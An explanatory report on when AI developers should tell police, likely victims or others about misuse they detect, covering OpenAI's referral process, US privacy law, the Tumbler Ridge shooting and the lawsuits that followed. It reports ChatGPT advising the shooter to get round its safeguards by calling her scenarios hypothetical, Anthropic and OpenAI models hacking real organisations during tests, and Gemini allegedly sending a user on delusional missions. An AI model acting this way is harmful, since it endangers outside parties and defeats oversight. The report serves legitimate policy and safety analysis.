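# Who should be told when an AI model is caught assisting a serious attack

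## What a company learns when it catches misuse, and whom it could tell

Companies that build AI models usually also run the services people use to access them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, keep records of what users type and what the models answer, and they search those records for misuse, meaning use of a model to plan or carry out harm. Occasionally they find something serious, such as a user describing a shooting, a hacker working through a company's network with the model's help, or a series of questions about explosives. The developer can close the account immediately. It then has to decide whether to tell anyone else, including the police, a regulator, rival developers, the target, the user and the public.

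Email and social media companies have long faced a similar problem, since they also hold private messages and sometimes find threats in them. But an AI developer's own product wrote half of the conversation. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks this affects what the company reports. He told the New York Times that OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology (*When chatbots are used to plan violence*, 2026, republished by The Star). OpenAI gave a different reason for caution, which was that a report might turn out to be nothing and still lead to a distressing police interrogation. The company could well have both motives.

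### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on 28 April 2026, describes how the company detects misuse. Automated systems first scan what users write and how their accounts behave. These systems include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as violent or harmless), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

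When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the flagged material and the surrounding conversation, and considers any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI uses human reviewers because software can pick up a worrying signal but miss the intent or nuance. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or send the case up for a closer look.

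If the offence merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement, including most bans over violence, ends there and involves only the company and the user.

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, and staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company makes a referral, meaning that it reports the user to the police on its own initiative. This standard is its referral threshold. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because a user can be dangerous without naming a target, a weapon and a date in a chat.

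OpenAI does not describe what its investigators look at beyond the chats. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the New York Times about comparable work, which involves finding out where the user lives, what they have posted before and on other platforms, and whether they seem to have the means to follow through. Very little of that is in a chat log, so a developer that wants to judge a threat well has to look elsewhere for facts about a person it may know only by an email address.

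Banning someone also ends the developer's view of their activity, at least under that account. De Mello Barreto (2025) points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that a malicious user can move to another company's model after a ban, or spread the work over several models from the start. The developer that first noticed the danger then has only a record that is going out of date.

### What the records hold in four kinds of case

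How much a company knows depends heavily on what sort of misuse it has found.

**Talk of violence.** When a user talks about violence, the company has little evidence beyond the words themselves. The user may describe an attack, ask about past shootings or voice a grudge. Marple thinks a chat is easier to judge than a web search, because a search for "how to bomb" is cryptic and a conversation gives far more context. But the same words can come from a novelist, someone indulging a fantasy, or a researcher testing how the chatbot handles an invented but credible-sounding threat. Treating any of these as a real plan would be a false positive. The opposite error, missing a real threat, is worse for the victims. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in 2025 without telling the police, after finding no imminent and credible plan. Months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler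 Ridge, British Columbia.

**Weapons questions with an unclear purpose.** Five days before a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025, its driver, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, asked ChatGPT about Tannerite, an explosive similar to dynamite. He asked how much he could legally buy, what calibre of gun would set it off, and where he could get supplies on his route from Colorado to Nevada. He also asked which phones could be activated without personal information. A hobbyist might ask almost any of these questions, and they look ominous only when read together. After the police identified Livelsberger, an OpenAI investigator checked whether he had used ChatGPT and found the chats, and the company gave the logs to the Las Vegas police. Later in 2025, OpenAI set up an internal alert channel for worrying activity. Questions about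 pathogens are similarly hard to judge, and the stakes are higher, because they may come from a student or from someone planning to release a pathogen.

Models now work as agents that can run commands on other computers, read the results and decide what to do next. If a hacker uses one to break into a network, the commands and replies pass through the developer's service. The developer's record may then contain the victim's network address, the passwords that worked and the files that the hacker took. This leaves the developer much less to guess about intent, though it still has to rule out that the user is a tester whom the victim hired to probe its defences. It may also have no idea who the user is. If the hacker only asks the model for code and runs it elsewhere, the log will contain the code but no record of the attack.

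A model can attack a third party without being asked to. There may then be no malicious user, so "misuse" is not quite the right word. Anthropic set its models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which they had to break into a fictional system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured outside testing environment left a connection open, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to GovTech, Anthropic found this out only by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that two of the organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed the activity, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. For those victims, the developer's logs were the only source of warning, and the same could well be true when a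 human user directs the intrusion.

Anthropic searched because of a disclosure by OpenAI. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had reached some of its internal data and credentials. It had seen the break-in itself and suspected an autonomous agent, but did not yet know whose. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open AI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible and had been undergoing an internal evaluation of their hacking abilities.

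By September OpenAI was notifying dozens of outside parties in stages, starting with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed a website, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI had first understood the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had used illegitimate strategies to solve hard tasks. So a developer may give the wrong cause in its first notice, even when it controls every log.

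### Whom the company could tell

The possible recipients can do very different things with a warning, and they need different facts in order to do them.

| Recipient | What it could do | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Find and question the user, prevent an attack, seek a warrant for more data | Who or where the user is, the relevant messages, why the danger looks real and near |
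| Regulator | Compare incidents across companies, investigate weak safeguards | What the model did and which safeguard failed; seldom the user's name |
| Other developers | Look for the same person or method on their own services | Account details, network addresses, the pattern of requests |
| Targets | Close a breach and change passwords; if threatened in person, take precautions | For a breach, the time, method and systems affected; for a threat, its nature and timing |
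| The user | Stop, or appeal against a mistaken ban | Which rule the company applied and how to appeal |
| The public | Take precautions, judge the developer, press for new rules | What happened and how serious it was, without private details |

The possible recipients differ most in whether they need to know who the user is. The police can do little without some way to find the user, while a regulator studying why a safeguard failed usually doesn't need a name. A company whose network has been breached needs indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that its staff can search for in their own systems. It can start repairs before anyone identifies the attacker.

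Some responses to an incident have to be immediate. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, detected its agents taking unauthorised actions on the internet, it quickly declared an incident, stopped the tests and sealed off the affected systems, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A public account can come later and leave out names, like the anonymised summaries OpenAI published of what its models had done.

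Some people do not fit neatly into any of the rows. OpenAI may notify a teenager's parents if it detects signs of acute distress and the family has linked its accounts. It tells the parents only what they need to support the child and does not show them the chats. In April it announced a "trusted contact" feature that lets an adult choose someone for the company to notify. The user is also not always the suspect. In September OpenAI reported removing user images that had ended up on hosting sites because of its models' behaviour.

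People outside the developer who could be told about an incident may have no way of knowing to ask. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real systems during tests run by a company called Irregular. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined to tell reporters whether the same flaw had affected other clients, saying its investigation was still going on.

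### What American law permits, and what it requires

The main federal law on disclosing private messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Section 2702 (reproduced by FindLaw) forbids companies that offer certain communication and computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications. One exception, called emergency disclosure, lets a provider give the contents to a governmental entity without a court order if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone at risk of death or serious injury and that the authorities need the messages immediately.

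The exception is narrow. It allows disclosure only to the government, so it does not authorise a company to send a threatening chat to the person under threat or to a rival developer. The danger must be physical, so the theft of a retailer's customer files would not qualify, although an attack that disabled a hospital's equipment might. The company may hand over only communications that relate to the emergency. Such an emergency can be hard to recognise. Someone reading Livelsberger's questions five days before the explosion would have seen a man asking what he could legally buy.

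A provider may also disclose contents with the user's consent, or where necessary to protect its own rights or property. Technology companies typically try to obtain consent through their privacy policies, though de Mello Barreto notes that it is often in question whether this is legally sufficient. Under the Act, a company may share customer information other than the content of messages, such as the name on an account, with anyone except a governmental entity without meeting the emergency test. Giving it to the government requires an emergency or another listed ground. A developer that catches a hacker could therefore pass account details to another developer more easily than the hacker's prompts. The Act will often have little bearing when a developer's own model attacks someone during an internal test, because the logs contain no customer's messages.

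Each exception uses the word "may", so the statute lets a company that meets the emergency test decide whether to call the police. By contrast, providers that detect child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, although federal law does not require them to search for it. Marple recalled that when he worked at OpenAI, the investigations team contacted law enforcement mainly about such material. For other dangerous uses, de Mello Barreto found in 2025 that AI companies had legal ways to share threats with the authorities but no clear obligation to do so.

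Even where the Stored Communications Act only permits a company to disclose misuse, other laws may require it to. California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents. A court could also find that a company had a duty to warn, which is a legal obligation to alert the police or a likely victim to a threat from someone else. OpenAI is contesting such a claim in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, want Congress to state in the Act that its key disclosure exceptions allow disclosure but do not require it.

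### Whether the Act covers chatbot conversations

The Act probably covers chatbot companies, but no court has squarely decided this. It applies to electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Donovan Estrada, a Denver lawyer, argues in Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) that a chatbot company may be both, since it transmits prompts and answers over the internet and keeps them as a chat history. He found no reported decision on whether a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication.

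Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, is more confident. She argues that for over twenty years courts have readily treated traffic between a person and a website as electronic communication, although only a computer is at the other end. They have counted search queries as contents, and she would count both the user's prompt and the model's reply. Federal investigators seem to agree. An agent seeking ChatGPT records cited the Act in his warrant application, though Pfefferkorn concedes that he may have copied the wording from his usual template for email cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) also treats the Act as bearing on police access to chatbot data, and notes that investigators may already be seeking warrants under it.

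The best reason for doubt is a 2024 ruling in a murder case. The California Court of Appeal held that the Act's limits on disclosure did not apply to Snap and Meta, because the two social media companies could access and use their customers' information for their own business purposes. Parts of the statute leave room for this reading, since they protect material that a remote computing service holds solely to provide storage or processing, if the company has no authority to access the contents for other purposes. Chatbot companies often keep conversations to improve their models, so the court's reasoning could apply to them too.

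In *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* (2024), Pell and Salgado criticised the ruling as upsetting decades of settled understanding. The case went to the California Supreme Court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists it as pending there and records that the Chamber filed a brief supporting the opposite reading. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a 2026 conference panel of privacy lawyers, who thought that many chatbots likely fall under the Act but accepted that its technical and outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

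If a court did rule that the Act does not cover chatbots, developers would no longer need the Act's emergency exception to show a chat to the police, and the Act would no longer bar them from sending chats to a target or a rival company. Their own privacy promises and other privacy laws might still limit what they share, and the ruling would not create a new duty to share anything.

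## The case for a legal duty to warn police and likely victims

People who want the law to compel a warning usually begin with the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had read some of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT and considered telling the police. It has since said it would tell them if it found the same account today.

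### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police because, O'Leary wrote, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's threshold for referral required.

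About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do about the chats, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Some thought the chats pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reported that OpenAI had confirmed staff considered a referral.

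The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Officers had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24. Mother Jones (2026) reports that they went to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they also took guns from the house and later returned them. Those were not the guns she used in the attack.

After the ban she opened a second account. OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users failed to flag her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

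On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, where she shot dead five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. The attack injured about two dozen other people. OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later.

In a letter on 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and that under the new protocol it would refer the June 2025 account. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "grossly insufficient", according to The Next Web (2026).

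Supporters of a duty treat O'Leary's statement as an admission that the old threshold was too high. That reading is fair, but OpenAI made the statement after learning which of its banned users had become a killer. O'Leary didn't say how many other accounts OpenAI would report to the police under the new criteria, so it is hard to tell whether they would identify dangerous users more accurately or just lead to more reports.

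The public learned little about the chats until September 2026, when Mother Jones published what it said were extracts. The Canadian Press noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) that the magazine did not disclose its sources. According to the magazine, OpenAI closed the first account because Van Rootselaar had asked for advice about mass killings set in a famous, real shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her scenarios as fictional or hypothetical and leaving out real places. After she added the word "hypothetically", it discussed how a particular shotgun would perform in a crowded classroom. Another report in November described ChatGPT praising an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggesting improvements.

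A court has since supported part of this account. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that OpenAI's logs of the conversations be released on 8 December, over the company's objections. She withheld the passages on weapons and explosives, which involved "tactical advice and operational guidance", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs therefore contain such advice, but this does not confirm every line the magazine printed.

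### What the victims' lawyers allege

The lawyers suing OpenAI say that it knew more than it has admitted. They allege that its investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They say Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", which means the lawyers believe it but cannot yet prove it at first hand.

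OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In the statement NPR quoted, Kwon disputed who had made the decision and why, but he did not deny that investigators had recommended a referral.

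The specialists' recommendation matters more to the legal argument than Lehane's role. If OpenAI's specialists judged the threat credible and asked to report it, even a very narrow duty would have covered the case. If they judged it worrying but not credible, as O'Leary's letter implies, the victims need a duty that applies even when the company honestly thinks there is nothing to report.

They also have to show that a call would have made a difference. Mother Jones thought this was hard to know because there had been so many earlier warnings. The police could have had eight months to act, and chats about mass killing might have looked more serious to officers who had once taken guns from the same house. But the police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times without preventing the attack, and nothing in the public record suggests what they would have done with one more report.

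### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The legal model for a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. The police found him rational, made him promise to stay away from Tarasoff and let him go. Nobody warned her, and Poddar killed her.

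Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect others once the therapist determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. The state legislature wrote the principle into a statute in 1985 and changed the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect" in 2013. A therapist now meets it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police.

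Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 American states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims. Another 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat but do not require it, and four recognise no such duty. In ten of the states that do recognise one, it comes from court decisions rather than a statute.

The clinicians in Tarasoff did call the police, which people who cite the case in support of calling the police tend to overlook. A law that required only a police report would have made no difference to Tarasoff. The court had reason to ask what the therapists owed to her as well, and California's present statute accordingly names both the police and the likely victim as recipients of a warning.

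### How far a chatbot company resembles a therapist

Therapists struggle to show that they can predict violence, even with professional training. Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, doubts that the people who review chats for AI companies can do better. Reviewers also have less information, since a therapist can question a patient and see him again, while a reviewer has only a transcript. But OpenAI's staff already decide whether a threat is credible and imminent, and a legal duty would let a court ask afterwards whether they decided reasonably. Their lack of clinical training seems a good reason for judges to be lenient about honest mistakes, but a weaker reason for having no duty at all.

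The company's relationship with the user is a bigger obstacle. Under the common law, a bystander generally has no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime, even if a phone call would be enough. Therapists are an exception because they have taken on a particular responsibility for the patient, whereas a chatbot company just has a customer who accepted its terms of service. Lior sees an advantage in this looser relationship, because a therapist has to break a strict duty of confidentiality to give a warning and an American chatbot company does not. That removes one objection to a duty to warn, but it is not a reason to impose one.

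A better reason may be that the company's product took part in the conversation. Poddar's therapist did not help him plan, but if the reported extracts are genuine, ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar advice about weapons. Michael German, a former FBI agent who distrusts this kind of reporting to police, told Mother Jones that a company whose product encourages people to do harm should be liable for it. But this argument makes the company answerable for what its model wrote, so OpenAI could satisfy it by building a chatbot that reliably refuses to help, without ever calling the police.

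Tarasoff also had an identifiable victim, because Poddar had named her. In June 2025 Van Rootselaar had apparently named a shopping mall. A duty to warn likely victims would have led OpenAI to warn the mall's owners but not the school in Tumbler Ridge. Courts that followed Tarasoff have differed over how specifically a threat must identify a person, according to Lior. Some ask only whether the harm was foreseeable. A user who followed ChatGPT's reported advice to leave out real places would remove the detail that the stricter courts look for.

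Warnings to individuals would make more sense in a case like that of the Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and violently threatening 11 women. According to court documents, he used ChatGPT as a "therapist" to justify his thinking. If he identified any of the women in his chats, a warning could have reached someone able to act on it. When a user talks about killing people without identifying anyone, only the police can do much, because they can investigate the suspect without knowing the target.

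A therapist also sees only dozens of patients, whereas ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when Mother Jones wrote about it in April 2026, and handled more than 2.5 billion queries a day. Violent language is common online, and Lior expects that a broad duty would produce many false positives. She also argues that if knowing about a threat creates liability, a company can protect itself by monitoring less, although she thinks courts would probably refuse to excuse deliberate blindness.

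Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a narrow duty that begins only when an automated system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. This keeps the number of warnings manageable and would cover the June 2025 account. Companies would still have some incentive to pass fewer flags to human reviewers, since that could reduce their legal exposure. The duty would also miss most business customers. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through corporate plans, and an industry source told Mother Jones that AI companies typically promise to look at such accounts only in exceptional circumstances. A threat assessment specialist who described half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots told the magazine that most of them concerned possible violence in corporate workplaces.

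### Who should judge the evidence

The best argument for a duty is that almost nobody except the company can see the evidence. This argument does not depend on treating OpenAI as a therapist. A classmate or a stranger may notice a threat on social media and call the police, but a conversation with a chatbot has no such audience. In Finland, a boy who stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, according to court documents reported by CNN. He had made hundreds of queries, some of them about stabbing techniques and hiding evidence. If the company says nothing in such a case, the people around the attacker have no other way to learn what is in the chats.

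The company also lacks information that the police have. Reviewers at OpenAI could read Van Rootselaar's chats but probably knew nothing about the fire, the confiscated guns or her detentions under the Mental Health Act. The police knew about all of these but had not seen the chats. Threat assessment specialists, who combine mental health and police expertise, told Mother Jones that before many mass shootings, several people each knew of some warning signs but nobody combined what they knew. A company employee will usually find that a chat log alone doesn't prove an imminent plan, but the police can consider the more useful question of whether the log changes what they already know about someone.

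Supporters also distrust the company's motives. Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it." Organisations also worry about making a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it", a threat assessment leader in American law enforcement told Mother Jones. A legal duty would make the decision easier for an employee who wants to report, because senior staff could not overrule the law to protect the company's reputation. It would also stop a company from quietly raising its threshold for reporting when public attention moves on.

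OpenAI's conduct since the shooting gives this argument some support. It is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). In California it tried to keep the chat logs sealed. An RCMP spokesman did say in September that every company that received a request in the investigation had complied, but the police could not have made a request in 2025 about an account they didn't know existed.

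The main objection is that a duty would turn a chat service into an investigator. This risk is greatest if legislators copy Tarasoff word for word, because it makes therapists liable for failing to act on dangers they "should" have identified, as well as on those they did identify. Applying that standard to a company with hundreds of millions of users would invite a lawsuit after every attack in which the killer had used a chatbot. The company could defend itself by searching far more conversations, looking into users' lives outside the chat, and reporting anyone it could not rule out. It would have a strong incentive to do all of this if the law penalized only failures to report and not mistaken reports.

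German, the former FBI agent, said that such monitoring "produces lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports they received. Lior warns that an overly broad duty could lead governments to collect and misuse sensitive information, and might violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), a Canadian law professor's response to the shooting, favours making the companies disclose more about how they handle such cases.

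A legislature could answer much of this by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. American law already works this way for child sexual abuse material. However, an abusive image is usually illegal by itself, while whether a violent chat is a threat depends on facts about the person who wrote it. A duty to report does not settle whether the company or the police should have to look for those facts.

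The effect of a legal duty therefore depends heavily on what triggers a report. A law requiring companies to report every threat their own reviewers judged credible would intrude very little on other users. But on OpenAI's account of what happened in June 2025, it would have changed nothing in the Tumbler Ridge case, because the company's reviewers had judged otherwise. If the law instead required a report whenever a human reviewer confirmed a ban for planning or fantasising about a mass killing, OpenAI would have had to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the RCMP whatever it thought of the threat. It would also have had to report an unknown number of novelists and angry teenagers. Supporters who say that police should do the judging are asking for this second rule, and they should accept that many of the reports would reveal no real threat.

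### The lawsuits

The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting could sue without new legislation, because a court can recognise a new duty of care in a negligence case. The parents of a girl critically wounded at the school sued first, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia in March 2026, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the planning, according to Fortune (2026). In April seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco. They claimed that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the chats and that ChatGPT was a defective product that had failed to challenge the shooter or direct her to real-world help, according to Michigan Public (2026). Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in San Francisco on 2 September.

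The province sued later that month in the same court. It too alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reported. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also says they raise issues of British Columbian law. If a court agrees, Tarasoff will be at most a persuasive foreign precedent. Corley's order of 3 December dealt with public access to the logs and did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

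The plaintiffs suing over the shooting at Florida State University are asking for a broader duty. Phoenix Ikner is accused of killing two people and injuring six in April 2025. Chat logs obtained by a Tallahassee television station show him asking ChatGPT when the student union would be busiest and, three minutes before the shooting began, how to take the safety off a shotgun. OpenAI says it identified his account after learning of the attack and then gave the information to the police. If so, no employee had decided to keep quiet, and Lior's narrow duty would not apply. The plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that OpenAI should have noticed the danger before the attack. OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general is separately conducting a criminal investigation into the company over the shooting.

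*Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, falls between the two. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, killed himself in October 2025 after what his father's complaint calls a romantic attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini sent him on delusional missions, including one in which he went armed to the area around Miami's airport and came close to a mass casualty attack. He also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that Google never restricted it. Google replied that its safeguards "generally perform well" but that AI models are not perfect. The father is suing for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. Lior suggests that the flags could also support a duty to protect, which Google might have met by cutting off the account or alerting the authorities. Whether her narrower version would apply depends on whether a person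 at Google ever read the flagged chats.

State governments have mostly sued over a failure to warn customers, rather than police or likely victims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company failed to warn users about the dangers of ChatGPT and marketed it as safe. The attorneys general of eight other states brought similar claims on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) by Tech Policy Press. They allege, among other things, that the chatbot assisted violence or failed to discourage it. These suits could be expensive for OpenAI and change how it designs its models, but a win for the states would not by itself oblige anyone to tell the police about a customer.

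### Proposals for legislation

After the shooting, Canadian authorities promised national rules requiring technology companies to report threats on their platforms, as the European Union's Digital Services Act already does for hosting services. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in September that Parliament would take up AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant the digital safety bill his government had already proposed or a separate law, according to *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026).

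In September Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies and the people in them accountable. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that the changes could cover recklessness, or knowledge that an AI program was capable of counselling a crime. Such a law would punish a company for helping an attacker, but Parliament would have to add a duty to report for it to cover a company that only stayed silent.

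In the United States, a state duty to warn could conflict with the federal Stored Communications Act. If the Act covers chatbots, a state law modelled on California's rule for therapists could require a company to show a threatened person messages that federal law forbids it to share. Even a report to the police would have to meet the Act's emergency test, which is harder to do eight months before an attack than on the morning of one. Judge Corley found on 3 December that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. But she was deciding whether to seal court records, and OpenAI had the burden of persuasion, so another judge could reach the opposite conclusion in a case about reporting. Congress could remove the conflict by writing the duty into federal law. Pell and Salgado, the two scholars who want to amend the Act, instead want Congress to confirm that disclosure is voluntary.

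## The case for letting the company decide under a published threshold

One way to avoid reporting novelists to the police is to let the company decide which cases to report. The company would have to publish the test that a case must meet, apply it case by case, and let an outside authority inspect the results.

The main argument for this arrangement is that context matters too much for a fixed rule. A legislature has to define its trigger before it sees the cases, while a reviewer who has the whole conversation can use whatever turns out to be important. OpenAI points out that a message may seem harmless on its own but more worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. A fixed trigger is also easy to avoid once people know it, as suggested by ChatGPT's reported advice to Van Rootselaar about calling her scenarios hypothetical.

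Reviewers can also choose a milder response than calling the police. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. If that happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account.

Companies can correct a bad rule faster than parliaments can. OpenAI loosened its referral criteria within 16 days of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian government introduced its bill in June, and a committee was still hearing witnesses in December. But a company can reverse a change just as quickly, so supporters of company discretion have good reason to want the threshold published.

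### The wording of the tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a short statement of when they will go to the authorities without a court order. OpenAI's threshold is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic generally gives governments user information only under valid legal process, such as a warrant. It makes an exception if it believes an emergency involves imminent physical harm or death and sharing the information without delay may help prevent it, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

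The table compares these two tests with the emergency exception in the American Stored Communications Act and the wording of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which would regulate chatbots and social media.

| Test | How sure | How soon | What harm | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Credible" risk | "Imminent" | Harm to others | OpenAI notifies the police |
| Anthropic | Company believes there is an emergency | "Imminent" | Physical harm or death | Anthropic may share information if this may help |
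| Stored Communications Act | Provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency | Authorities need the messages immediately | Death or serious physical injury | Provider may disclose to a governmental entity |
| Bill C-34 | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk | No time given | Death or serious bodily harm to another person | A regulator issues guidelines on when companies should notify the police |

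OpenAI has committed to notifying the police when a case meets its test. If it keeps quiet about a danger that its staff judged imminent and credible, critics can accuse it of breaking that commitment. Anthropic only reserves the right to share information, so it would not break a promise by staying silent.

Anthropic's wording also covers users who are a danger to themselves, while OpenAI's sentence about the police covers only harm to others. But Anthropic's wording requires the company to believe that disclosure might help. Neither test gives much guidance on data theft.

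Markus Brinsa, who runs the company SEIKOURI, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic's policies set out what it may do but leave out who decides, how quickly, and against what threshold. They also don't explain what happens to conversations that staff read and decide not to report. OpenAI has described more of its process, but its April post does not list the criteria its staff use to rate the risk.

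### How OpenAI changed its test

In June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning" in Van Rootselaar's chats and did not find it. By April 2026 the company was looking for an imminent and credible "risk" instead. A plan usually involves a target, a weapon and a time, and OpenAI no longer expects a user to have stated these in a chat.

The new test is hard to interpret because it still uses the word "imminent." OpenAI has said that it would now refer the June 2025 account, yet the attack came eight months after the ban. Few people reading the published sentence would expect it to cover a danger that far off. Perhaps reviewers now treat a threat as imminent when they cannot tell how soon the user might act, or perhaps referrals depend mostly on the unpublished criteria.

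Either way, someone who had only the published test could not have predicted OpenAI's decision in the best-known case. That is a serious weakness in an arrangement that relies on the public being able to read the threshold. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing anonymized cases that fell just above and just below the line. It would have to choose them carefully, since a detailed guide to the threshold would also help users stay under it.

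### OpenAI's referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. ChatGPT had over 800 million users in the spring, so this is very roughly one referral per four million users. A duty to report every violent conversation would presumably produce far more referrals.

The figure is hard to interpret beyond that. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the reports. OpenAI also did not say how many reports concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the looser test has increased reporting.

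According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data in the first six months of 2026. Although the periods compared differ, OpenAI now seems to contact the police about possible violence much more often than governments send it emergency requests.

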